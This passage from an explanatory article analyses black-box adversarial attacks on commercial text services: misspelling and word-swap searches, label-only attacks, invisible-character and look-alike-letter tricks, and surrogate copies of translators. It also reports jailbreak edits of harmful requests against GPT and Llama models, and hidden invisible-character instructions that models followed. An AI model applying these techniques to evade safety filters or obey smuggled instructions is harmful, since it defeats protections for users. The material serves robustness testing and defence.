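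On that assumption, accuracy under attack is the original accuracy times the share of attacks that failed. For Google, this is 85.3% × (1 − 0.701) = 25.5%. If the success rate also counted reviews that Google had misclassified before the attack, the figure would be 29.9%. Li and colleagues mostly describe turning negative reviews positive. If they attacked only negative reviews, the calculation also assumes that each service was equally accurate on negative and positive ones.

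Converting the success rates does not change the order of the ten services here, but the attack changes it a great deal. IBM and Microsoft tie for first on unaltered reviews. Under attack, IBM falls to seventh and Microsoft ties with Amazon for last, while Google rises from sixth to second. The order also depends on the texts. On the collection of short reviews, which average 32 words, the same calculation puts Mashape seventh instead of first, with 3.7% accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues do not say how many reviews they sent to each service, so readers can't tell how much of a difference between two services is due to chance.

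The ranking changes again under a weaker attack. For comparison, the team ran DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that picks its edits at random, and let it change 10% of the words. It succeeded on 9.5% of attempts against TheySay, by far the lowest rate of the ten, and on 34.5% against IBM. TextBugger reached 94.3% and 97.1% on the same two services while changing fewer words, so TheySay appeared robust because DeepWordBug chose its edits poorly.

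Services with similar success rates can differ widely in the share of words the attack had to change. TextBugger needed to edit about three words per review on Amazon and about 19 on IBM. A tester who allowed only five edits might therefore have found a large gap between these two services, whose success rates in the table are 100% and 97.1%. The times are less informative because they also depend on the speed of the connection and the service. The 0.03 seconds for fastText reflects that Li and colleagues ran a ready-trained model downloaded from Facebook themselves instead of calling a hosted service. They do not report the number of queries, which would have been a better measure of the effort each attack took.

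On IMDB, texts made on the team's own models fooled the five targets tested 14.5 to 31.4% of the time, compared with 70.1 to 100% for direct searches on the same targets. Much of TextBugger's success therefore came from adapting each text to the service's replies. The team reported its findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problems in their next versions, so the figures describe the services as they were in 2018.

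### Toxic comments and spelling correction

The toxicity test used Wikipedia comments from a public competition. Perspective, ParallelDots and Aylien supplied ready-made detectors. The team trained the other two targets, fastText and IBM's Natural Language Classifier, on 80% of the comments. As a possible defence, the team ran the altered texts through Microsoft's spelling checker before the detectors scored them.

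| Target | Original accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack | Success rate after spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 98.7% | 60.1% | 39.4% | 35.6% |
| fastText | 84.3% | 58.2% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| IBM | 85.3% | 61.8% | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| Aylien | 74.5% | 68.4% | 23.5% | 42.7% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 82.1% | 13.0% | 40.3% |

Here the choice of measure does change the ranking. fastText has the lowest attack success rate, but Perspective has the highest accuracy under attack because it started with more correct answers. Jigsaw, which owns Perspective, also ran the competition that supplied the comments, so Perspective's model may have been trained on some of them.

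TextBugger's 60.1% for Perspective is higher than the 42% that *White-to-Black* reached with texts made on a surrogate. TextBugger could use Perspective's scores during its search, but the two studies also used different comments, edits and thresholds, so the gap does not measure how much those scores helped.

Spelling correction helped even more on the film reviews. It cut the attack's success rate from 70.1% to 22.2% on Google and from 100% to 20.8% on Amazon. Amazon had been far easier to fool than Google, but correction almost eliminated the difference. The most common edit on Amazon had been an inserted space, which a spelling checker can often undo.

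These figures understate what an informed attacker could do, because the team made the texts to fool services without a checker. An attacker could put the same checker in front of the service and search for edits that still fool the service after correction. Li and colleagues suggest using more word swaps, since the checker reversed fewer than 10% of those. They do not report how correction affected unaltered texts, although Hosseini and colleagues had expected spelling checks to cause more false alarms.

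### Does an edited text keep its meaning?

To check whether the original labels still applied after the edits, Li and colleagues asked 297 people to label 500 original texts and 500 altered ones that the targets had misclassified. The readers correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They noticed 30.1% of the program's edits, compared with 38.0% of the errors already in the texts.

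This is good evidence that few of the attacks succeeded by changing the right answer. It is stronger than the human check in *White-to-Black*, where annotators did not judge the comments that had fooled Perspective. But half of the altered texts came from attacks on the team's own models, and the published average does not separate the services. Readers might have had more trouble with the 19 edits per review on IBM than with the three on Amazon. The team also asked readers about sentiment and toxicity, not about meaning. In a 200-word review, the sentiment is usually clear from the rest of the text even if one edited sentence makes no sense.

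Word swaps are the most doubtful edits. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that only swaps words, and reported that it preserved meaning and grammar. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, and required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler got 3.28, and another word-swapping attack, based on a genetic algorithm, got 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". The model then classified the review as negative, which was arguably correct.

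Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler under stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the encoded sentences, and rejected any edit that introduced an error their grammar checker could detect. They attacked BERT, a Google language model they had trained to classify reviews. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop, since removing it alone raised the IMDB rate to 87.1%.

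TextBugger's limit of 0.8 looks very loose beside 0.98, especially as it applies to the whole review, where a few edits hardly change the overall meaning. But Morris and colleagues did not test TextBugger. They class it as a misspelling attack, and they consider a misspelling to preserve meaning as long as readers can correct it. Word swaps were also among TextBugger's least used edits, so TextFooler's collapse under stricter limits does not show that TextBugger would collapse too.

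Later research explains why so many word swaps fail. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that takes its synonyms from a dictionary-like database. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the word's meaning in the text. For example, "urge" can be a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it". They also examined each word's 30 nearest neighbours in a vector space adjusted to pull synonyms together. On average, only about one of the 30 was a synonym in any sense. TextBugger uses only the five nearest neighbours, which should be closer in meaning, but its vector space lacks that adjustment.

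Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, estimated how such errors add up. They asked people whether individual swaps preserved the meaning of the surrounding words, and counted an altered text as valid only if all its swaps did. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps were valid, so if swaps are independent, a text with three swaps would be valid only 1.4% of the time (0.24³). After averaging over the actual numbers of swaps, they concluded that 96 to 99% of the successes of four attacks were invalid. They also criticised the limits Morris and colleagues had chosen, because these reject some swaps that people accept.

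The result is very different if a swap only has to preserve the label that readers give the text. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people read texts from nine word-swapping attacks. They gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts, compared with 88.78% of unaltered ones. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly lower than for unaltered texts. A swap can therefore spoil a phrase and still leave the sentiment clear. The label is the better standard for testing a sentiment service, because the service returns only a sentiment. By this standard, most of TextFooler's successes were real errors by the model.

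The same readers thought 60.33% of the altered texts looked computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the unaltered ones. Whether that matters depends on the attacker's aim. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that someone who wants to get an insult past a filter only needs readers to understand it, however odd it looks. They concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

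To imitate ordinary attackers, Chen and colleagues built a label-only attack from simple typing tricks and harmless extra words. On a model that detects hateful tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, while TextFooler, which makes more careful edits, succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78. On spam emails, however, the simpler attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time.

### Searching with labels only

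Chen and colleagues also objected that real filters often return only a decision. TextBugger can't rank words on such a service. A tester can instead use edits that need no search, such as invisible characters, or start from a text the service already gets wrong, as label-only attacks on image classifiers do.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) took the latter approach. It first replaces many words with randomly chosen near-synonyms until the label flips. It then tries to restore original words or find better substitutes while keeping the wrong label. The label is much more informative at this stage, because changing one word back often corrects it.

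The program records the results of its replacements in a table of weights, all starting at zero. If it replaces word a with word b at some position and the service is still wrong, it raises the weight of b by 0.5 and lowers the weight of a by 1. The total for that position therefore falls, which marks the position as unimportant and makes the program more likely to choose it again and perhaps restore the original word. If the service becomes right, the program undoes the replacement and changes both weights in the opposite direction. It also combines parts of different successful texts to keep the search from getting stuck. An attack counts as a success if fewer than a quarter of the words differ from the original at the end.

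Yu and colleagues tested TextHacker on Amazon's sentiment service with up to 2,000 queries per text. Because queries cost money, they used only 20 IMDB reviews. TextHacker succeeded on 15 of them (75%) and two older label-only attacks on 13 each (65%), a difference that could easily be chance. TextHacker was also faster, taking 5.7 minutes per attack compared with 8.7 and 9.3, and changed 3.1% of the words.

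TextBugger had reached a 100% success rate on the same service four years earlier. This does not show that hiding scores would protect Amazon, because TextBugger could misspell words while TextHacker could only replace them, and Amazon may have changed its model in the meantime. On a BERT model trained on the same kind of reviews, TextHacker had a success rate of 81.5%, compared with 50.9% and 60.3% for two attacks that used scores. Those two attacks use queries inefficiently, so the result does not show that labels are as useful as scores.

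The human check was small and did not cover the Amazon texts. Twenty volunteers labelled 20 short reviews that TextHacker had altered to fool BERT, and 84.5% of their labels matched the original labels. If the same share applied to the Amazon texts, about two of the 15 successes would not be real failures of the service.

### An attacker that learns from its target

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small part of a BERT model to propose replacements for words or punctuation marks. It uses reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the drop in the target's confidence in the right answer, so training needs the target's scores but not its gradients. When attacking a new text, the program deletes each token in turn to find the three most important, then tries up to 40 proposals for each until the label changes or the queries run out.

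The main test was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On three sets of sentence pairs, the attack cut the target's accuracy to 2.03, 0.90 and 0.80%, using 13 to 16 queries on average. All three targets were BERT classifiers that the team could query freely, not commercial services. The query counts also exclude training, during which the attacker needs the target's scores for many texts. Someone paying for each request would need a budget for far more than 20 queries, at least until the cost of training was spread over many texts.

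Training contributed less than the headline figure suggests, since the same search with an untrained proposal model already cut accuracy to 5.73, 3.00 and 2.10%. Many of the altered texts may also be invalid. Their average similarity to the originals, measured with the encoder that TextBugger uses, was 0.65 to 0.73, below TextBugger's minimum of 0.8. The reward formula includes a similarity term, but the team set its weight to zero in these tests. They report no human check, although changing one word in a short sentence can easily change whether it follows from another. The true failure rate is therefore lower than the 2% accuracy implies, by an unknown amount.

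A separate experiment tested two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.4-mini, along with Llama 2 7B, whose weights anyone can download. The team edited harmful requests and measured how often the models' replies remained safe. To save money, they trained the attacker on Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with public weights, so this is partly a surrogate attack.

Llama Guard 4 rated 11.5% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies safe, while OpenAI's own moderation service rated 42.0% safe. The team ran the attack separately for each judge, so the gap reflects differences in both the replies and the judges' standards. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 92.6% and 84.0% respectively, so the newer model mostly withstood the attack. The team did not test the more advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they could have lost their accounts for sending even a few such requests.

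## Invisible characters in the input of cloud text services

TextBugger needed each service's scores to choose its edits, and a reader could notice the changes. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) used no scores and inserted zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen, into hateful tweets. They sent the tweets to twelve services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The output changed for eleven of the services, and heavily for eight of those.

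### What a reader sees and what the software receives

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard most software uses, gives every character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by digits and letters. Some code points have no visible shape and only affect formatting. For example, the zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break.

| Stored text | Code points | On screen |
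|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | U+0073 U+006F U+0075 U+0070 | soup |
| Same word with a zero-width space | U+0073 U+006F U+200B U+0075 U+0070 | soup |

The word "soup" with an invisible character between "so" and "up" looks the same as "soup" in common fonts, but it has five characters. The effect depends on how the service splits text into tokens. Software with a vocabulary of whole words will not find the five-character version there, so it either drops the word or replaces it with a placeholder for unknown words. Software that splits words into fragments may read "so" and "up" as separate words. Software that reads single characters and drops any that aren't in its vocabulary recovers "soup".

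*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how invisible characters can damage a translation by splitting words into fragments. A translation model published by Facebook correctly translated "And I think about my father" into French. With an invisible character after the "a" of "about", the output contained the stray phrase "un bout de course". In another version, an invisible character split "father" into "fat" and "her", and the translation mentioned "masse adipeuse", or fatty tissue.

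Pajola and Conti measured how much the splitting matters by training their own sentiment classifiers on tweets. Four were neural networks that differed only in whether they read words or characters and how they handled unknown ones. The table gives the share of about 75,000 negative tweets that each network labelled positive.

| Network reads | Unknown items | Original tweets | One invisible character per negative word | One between all its letters |
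|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Dropped | 6.93% | 37.75% | 37.19% |
| Words | Placeholder | 6.25% | 37.29% | 36.62% |
| Characters | Placeholder | 7.57% | 12.53% | 21.34% |
| Characters | Dropped | 5.27% | 3.72% | 3.72% |

A single invisible character made a word unrecognisable to the networks that read words, so adding more did no further harm. The last network drops invisible characters, so they did not harm it. Dropping them should have restored the original tweets exactly and left the error rate unchanged, but the error rate fell. The program that inserted the characters probably changed something else as well, perhaps the spacing.

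### Twelve services, the same tweets

For the commercial test, Pajola and Conti started with 1,430 tweets from an existing collection of hate speech. They used VADER, a free sentiment tool, to identify negative words and discarded the tweets in which it found none, leaving 1,094. They made two altered copies of each remaining tweet, one with a single invisible character in the middle of every negative word and one with an invisible character between all the letters of those words. They chose these edits without using the services' replies.

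The table shows the median result for eleven of the services. For sentiment and toxicity, it gives the service's own score from 0 to 1. For translation from English into Italian, it gives the BLEU score of the new translation, measured against the service's translation of the original tweet. IBM's Tone Analyzer returns a list of emotions, so its figure is the number of emotions on both the old and new lists divided by the number on at least one of them.

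| Task | Service | Original | One per word | Between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | Amazon | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Negative sentiment | Google | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Negative sentiment | IBM | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Negative sentiment | Microsoft | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Toxicity | Google (Perspective) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | Microsoft | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
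| Translation | Amazon | reference | 100 | 83 |
| Translation | IBM | reference | 100 | 58 |
| Translation | Google | reference | 63 | 40 |
| Translation | Microsoft | reference | 47 | 34 |
| Emotional tone | IBM | reference | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The twelfth service, also from IBM, estimates a writer's personality from a body of text. It treated each set of tweets as the work of one person. When the tweets had invisible characters between all letters, its scores for all five personality traits dropped close to zero.

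Only Amazon's sentiment service was unaffected. The eleven failures include mild cases, because Pajola and Conti call a service vulnerable if its results shift at all. They class Perspective, Microsoft's toxicity detector and Amazon's translator as fairly resistant. Perspective's median score fell to 0.83, so a website using a threshold of 0.7 would still have flagged at least half of the altered tweets. The sentiment services of IBM and Microsoft failed in a way that matters to customers, since their scores for hateful tweets fell from above 0.9 to almost zero. The study doesn't report how many tweets changed label on the sentiment and toxicity services, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate for them. It does report that about 40% of the tweets were unaffected on IBM's Tone Analyzer.

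The toxicity results may also understate the problem. The words were chosen with VADER for their negative sentiment, and a toxicity detector may rely on different ones. Microsoft's detector also ran with spelling correction on, which could have repaired some words.

A low BLEU score shows only that the translation changed. The new translation could be equally good, and a few different words lower the score a lot when the tweet is short. Some of the changes were certainly errors. Google Translate turned an altered "I wanna kill you" into "ti voglio bene", which is Italian for "I love you".

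### A fault outside the model

When Pajola and Conti deleted the invisible characters before running VADER, its scores returned to their original distribution without any change to VADER itself. A service with an excellent model can fail this test because no earlier step removes the characters, and its owner can fix this by adding that step, without retraining the model.

Even services from one company seem to treat their input differently, since Amazon's translator reacted to invisible characters and its sentiment service did not. In 2018, TextBugger had fooled the sentiment service every time, most often by inserting a visible space. Amazon may have changed its model in between. A filter could also explain the difference, because it can safely delete a zero-width space from an English word but can't easily identify which visible spaces are mistakes. Pajola and Conti suggest instead that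 Amazon's software reads single characters, but an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

Preparing the test required no queries and no surrogate model. The test used VADER only to choose which words to alter, and a tester could skip that step by altering every word. All the services therefore received the same tweets, which makes their results easier to compare than results from a search that adapts to each service. Disputes over whether an edit changed the correct answer undermined many word swaps. This test avoids them because the altered tweet looks the same as the original to a human reader.

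### Searching for the most damaging places

Boucher and colleagues used the services' replies to decide where to make changes. Besides invisible characters, they tried three other changes to the encoding:

- They replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a".
- They stored letters in a different order and added control characters that restore the right order on screen.
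- They inserted extra letters, each followed by a backspace character that removes it from view.

Boucher and colleagues' program starts with a set of random placements of invisible characters and combines them into new ones. It keeps a new placement if it does at least as much damage as the old one. For translation, it measures damage by the number of single-character edits between the new output and the original output. They allowed at most five changes per text.

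The search cost money, so the attacks used only 20 sentences on Google's and Microsoft's translators and 50 on Perspective. These samples are too small to compare the services precisely. Sentences altered to attack one translator also lowered the other's BLEU score.

The program attacked a Facebook model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It targeted each of the three possible answers in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of attempts would have succeeded without any change to the input. It got the model to give the target answer in up to 80.0% of attempts with access to the model's probabilities and in up to 79.6% with only the labels, so hiding the probabilities would have given this model almost no protection.

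Invisible characters had no effect on three of the open models: a toxicity classifier, a model that finds names and a model that recognises emotions. The other kinds of change fooled all three. A service that passes Pajola and Conti's test may therefore still fail when a tester uses look-alike letters.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models often recover the text, but the result depends on the model and on where the characters are placed. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. They put invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark of school mathematics problems, so that "the" became six tokens. The open model Qwen3-30B solved 95.6% of the clean problems, 57.5% with one invisible character after each visible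 one, and 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell much less, from 94.4% to 88.5% and 70.6%.

Splitting the words caused little of this damage. A related model, Qwen3-32B, solved 93.0% of the problems when the team fed it the plain text one character at a time, compared with 95.6% normally, so most of the loss must have come from the meaningless tokens between the characters. When the team told Qwen3-30B to remove the noise first, its score with one invisible character rose from 57.5% to 72.8%.

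Invisible characters between words are much less harmful. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five small open models on 1,500 prompts with such characters. The models misunderstood 0.67% of them, compared with 0.27% without the characters. Two of the five were Llama models, a family that did very poorly on the altered mathematics problems of Zhuo and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the task, since understanding a request is easier than solving a mathematics problem.

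In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked commercial models trivia questions that contained a second instruction written in invisible characters. Without hints or tools, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and three Claude models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With decoding hints and a tool for running Python, Claude Opus 4 followed it every time in one encoding, and GPT-5.2 did so about 70% of the time in another. A model can't decode characters that never reach it, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was removing all invisible characters from incoming text. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, the security company FireTail found that Google's Gemini also passed invisible characters to the model.

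Look-alike letters still fool smaller classifiers. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing a fifth of the characters with look-alikes cut one model's detection rate for machine-written text from 100% to 59%. Popular language models recognise many look-alikes, but *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a variant of the digit 7 that Gemini did not recognise.

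None of these studies repeated the 2021 test on the same sentiment, toxicity and translation services. Pajola and Conti told all four companies about the problem, but the later results do not show which of the eleven affected services now clean their input.

### Cleaning the input and what it costs

The simplest defence is to delete invisible characters before the text reaches the model, but this works only for the characters on the filter's list. In 2021, Boucher and colleagues reported that a Google search for "The meaning of life" with 250 hidden zero-width joiners (U+200D) returned nothing, while the same search without them returned about 990 million results. For *Boosting Big Brother* (2023), Boucher, Pajola and colleagues published altered copies of 100 encyclopedia articles and searched for their ordinary titles. Google now found most pages with joiners, but generally missed those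 with zero-width spaces or look-alike letters. Bing apparently had no defence against any of these changes.

Many developers also normalise text, which means converting different encodings of a character to one standard form. Unicode defines four such procedures, as *Data interference* (2025) explains. A common choice, NFKC, turns variants such as extra-wide Latin letters into ordinary ones. It leaves zero-width spaces in place, so *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions from web pages, also strips control characters in a separate step. NFKC also keeps the Cyrillic "а" distinct from the Latin "a". A service could use an additional table to convert one to the other, but applying it to every text would corrupt Russian.

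Some languages need these invisible characters. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) to keep letters from connecting within a word, and in several Indian scripts joiners and non-joiners control how consonants combine. Joiners also merge several emoji into one, such as the family emoji. Graves therefore warns against stripping every zero-width character and recommends targeting the patterns that attackers use. For example, a filter could delete these characters only between Latin letters. This would have undone Pajola and Conti's edits, but it would leave Persian and Hindi text open to the same attack.

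*Bad Characters* offers two alternatives to deleting characters. One is to turn the text into an image and read it back with optical character recognition. This stopped every attack with invisible characters on the Facebook translator and most attacks with look-alike characters, but reading errors lowered the translator's BLEU score on ordinary sentences by 6.2%. The other is to add the invisible characters to the model's vocabulary, so that it no longer treats them as unknown. This keeps the spelling of Persian and Hindi intact, but the model then has to learn from its training data when the characters matter.

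## Copying three translation services in order to attack them

Boucher and colleagues tested their attack on only 20 sentences in Google's and Microsoft's translators because every step of their search cost money. Searching on a copy of the service avoids that charge. Papernot and colleagues used such copies in 2016 to attack digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

They trained neural network and logistic regression surrogates. Logistic regression is a simpler model that scores each digit by a weighted sum of the pixels. The table gives the share of 10,000 perturbed images that each service got wrong.

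| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

With 800 queries, the simpler surrogate did better against both services. Amazon's documentation described its model as a logistic regression. In the team's experiments, images made to fool one logistic regression also fooled another more than 94% of the time, but the rate between neural networks was sometimes as low as 49%. Google had not disclosed what kind of model it used.

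The perturbations were large, changing each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that large perturbations can raise error rates on many models just by damaging the image, even if the models share no weakness, and gives a limit of only about 0.06 as an example of a large perturbation. Papernot and colleagues report no control with random noise of the same strength. However, their other results suggest that damage was not the whole explanation. A neural network trained on the same digits misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of perturbed images, depending on which model the team had used to make them, and most of those perturbations were nearly as strong.

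Wallace and colleagues extended the method from digit classifiers to translation in 2020. They targeted three products that anyone could use: Google Translate, Microsoft's Bing translator and Systran's translator. Unlike a digit classifier, which can give only ten answers, a translator can give an enormous number.

### Why failures carry over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much damage an attack made on a surrogate should do to its target. As in HotFlip, the aim is to raise the model's loss, and the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input does so fastest. An attacker with full access to the target would follow the target's own gradient. An outsider has to follow the surrogate's gradient instead, and the result is approximately:

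increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × |g_T| × cos(g_S, g_T)

Here ε is the size of the perturbation, g_T is the target's gradient, |g_T| is its length, and g_S is the surrogate's gradient. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the target's gradient has length 2. An attacker with full access could raise the loss by 1.0, while one using a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.6 with the target's would raise it by 0.6. If the cosine is negative, the attack improves the target's answer.

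The formula separates two influences on transfer. A target with a long gradient is easy to fool whatever surrogate the attacker uses, while the cosine depends on how well the surrogate matches the target. Demontis and colleagues add a third influence, the stability of the surrogate. If retraining the surrogate on slightly different data would change its loss a lot, the search may find an input that works only against that surrogate. Simple models tend to be more stable, and in the team's experiments they usually made better surrogates than complex ones.

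*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) describes the same idea in terms of features, the patterns a model uses to reach its answer. Models trained for the same task share many features, but each also learns some of its own, and a perturbation that exploits features unique to one model will not transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives an example of a task on which adversarial inputs did not transfer at all between a linear model and a quadratic one.

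Two models can give identical answers but compute them differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves for a simple case that an attack on one such model's internal representations need not work on the other. Attacks on the input can transfer because both models take the same input. A tester can therefore use a copy's internals to guide the search for an attack, but the result must be a text that the tester can send to the real service.

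The formula is only a rough guide for text, because it assumes a small change and replacing one word with another is a large one. A tester also can't calculate the cosine, because the service's gradient is hidden. The tester can compare the outputs instead.

### Quality and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to measure a copied classifier. Accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct label, and fidelity is the probability that it gives the same label as the target, even when the target is wrong.

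The more accurate of two copies can be the less faithful to the original service. Suppose a review scorer labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. One copy also gets 90 right but makes its ten mistakes on other reviews, so it agrees with the scorer on only 80. Another copy gets 88 right, repeating all ten of the scorer's mistakes and adding two of its own, so it agrees with the scorer on 98. Someone who wants a free replacement for the scorer would choose the first copy, while a tester looking for the scorer's failures would choose the second.

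Jagielski and colleagues also measured how faithful a copy can be. They trained ten copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing, using the same labelled data and varying only the random choices made during training. The copies agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, but on only 67.1% of adversarial ones. When the team also fixed the random choices, leaving only tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement rose to just 93.7% and 73.6%. Copies that agree on most ordinary inputs can therefore still disagree on many adversarial ones, which matter most to a tester.

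The same team recovered the weights of a two-layer network without training a copy, but they needed the network's raw scores at very high precision. A tester who receives only translated sentences has to train a copy on them.

Counting identical answers works poorly for translation, since two systems seldom produce exactly the same sentence. Wallace and colleagues used BLEU instead. They measured quality by comparing a translation with a human one, and fidelity by comparing the copy's translation with the service's translation of the same sentence. They call the fidelity score inter-system BLEU.

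### Rehearsals on simulated services

Someone who copies a commercial translator knows neither its architecture nor its training data. To find out how much this matters, Wallace and colleagues built their own German-to-English translators, queried them as if they were hidden services, and trained copies on the resulting translations. The simulated service in the table is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern translators, and was trained on transcripts of TED talks.

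| System | BLEU on talks | BLEU on news | Similarity to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated service | 34.6 | 19.8 | |
| Copy with the same architecture and sentences | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Copy with different sentences | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| Copy with a different architecture | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Copy with both different | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |

The different text came from proceedings of the European Parliament, and the copies that used it needed three times as many sentences. The different architecture was a convolutional network, which reads text through a sliding window. When the team reversed the roles and used a Transformer to copy a convolutional service, the similarity was again 69.7.

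All four copies were close to the service in translation quality, within 0.9 BLEU on both kinds of text, but their similarity scores differed much more. For comparison, the team trained two Transformers on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Those two models had a similarity of 62.1, although neither had copied the other.

The last row of the table is therefore the least encouraging. A tester attacking a real service will usually have the wrong sentences and perhaps the wrong architecture. The copy trained with both disadvantages was only 1.1 points more similar to the service than two independent models were to each other. However, those two models were trained on the same data, which this copy never saw.

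A copy trained on the original sentences learned faster from the service's translations than the service had learned from human ones. Wallace and colleagues think this is because machine translations are simpler and therefore easier to learn. Using sentences from Parliament instead slowed the copying but did not prevent it.

### Google, Bing and Systran

For the real services, the team took about 4.5 million English sentences from the training data of a public translation competition. They had each service translate the sentences into German and trained a large Transformer on each service's translations. They first checked that the services had not been trained on this data, because that would have made them look unusually good on it.

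| English to German | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU on news, service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| BLEU on news, copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| BLEU on talks, service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| BLEU on talks, copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Similarity of copy and service on news | 65.6 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

The copies translated almost as well as the services, even on talks, which differed from the news-style text of the main test. Systran's service did worst on news, and so did its copy.

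A tester needs a copy that behaves like the original service more than one that translates well. One sentence the team published describes the photon as "an extraordinarily banal boson". Systran translated "boson" into German as "Sohn" (son), and the copy of Systran made the same mistake. A better translator would have got the word right, so its output would not have revealed Systran's error.

All three similarity scores exceed the 62.1 of the two independent models, but they are only roughly comparable with it. The 62.1 comes from translating talks from German into English, and the other scores come from translating news from English into German. A fairer baseline would be an English-to-German model trained on public data. The team trained one for a later experiment but does not report how similar its translations were to Google's.

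They also copied Google's Nepali-to-English system, a language pair with much less public training data. Google scored 22.1 BLEU, the copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1. For such a pair, copying can give a tester a much better surrogate than any system available for download.

Wallace and colleagues estimate that the German data could have cost as little as $10. At five seconds per sentence, a program that types 4,468,840 sentences into a translator's free demonstration page needs 6,207 hours of computer time, and the cheapest rented machine cost $0.0016 an hour. Through the official APIs, the same 641 million characters would have cost $12,803 at Google and $6,000 at Bing. None of these figures includes the cost of training the copy, and the $10 estimate holds only if the provider does not block the program.

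The number of queries is less impressive than the price. Liu and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per text in their direct search on Jev, so 4.5 million queries would be enough for direct searches on more than 2,200 texts. Copying saves queries only if the tester wants to attack many texts, but it also gives the tester access to gradients.

### Searching the copy

The attack on the copies resembles HotFlip, which the *White-to-Black* team used to choose characters, but it replaces tokens. A translator represents each token in its vocabulary as a vector called an embedding. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and gᵢ the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to eᵢ. In this attack, a low loss means that the copy is close to producing what the attacker wants. The program therefore looks for the replacement that minimises:

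(e′ − eᵢ) · gᵢ

The difference e′ − eᵢ is the step from the old token to the new one, and its dot product with the gradient gᵢ estimates the resulting change in the loss. Since eᵢ is the same for all candidates, the program only has to minimise e′ · gᵢ, which it can calculate quickly for the whole vocabulary.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token's embedding were (1.0, 0.5) and the gradient were (0.4, −0.2). A replacement at (0.2, 0.9) is a step of (−0.8, 0.4), so the estimated change is −0.32 − 0.08 = −0.40, which should help the attack. A replacement at (1.3, 0.1) is a step of (0.3, −0.4), so the estimated change is 0.12 + 0.08 = +0.20, which should hurt it.

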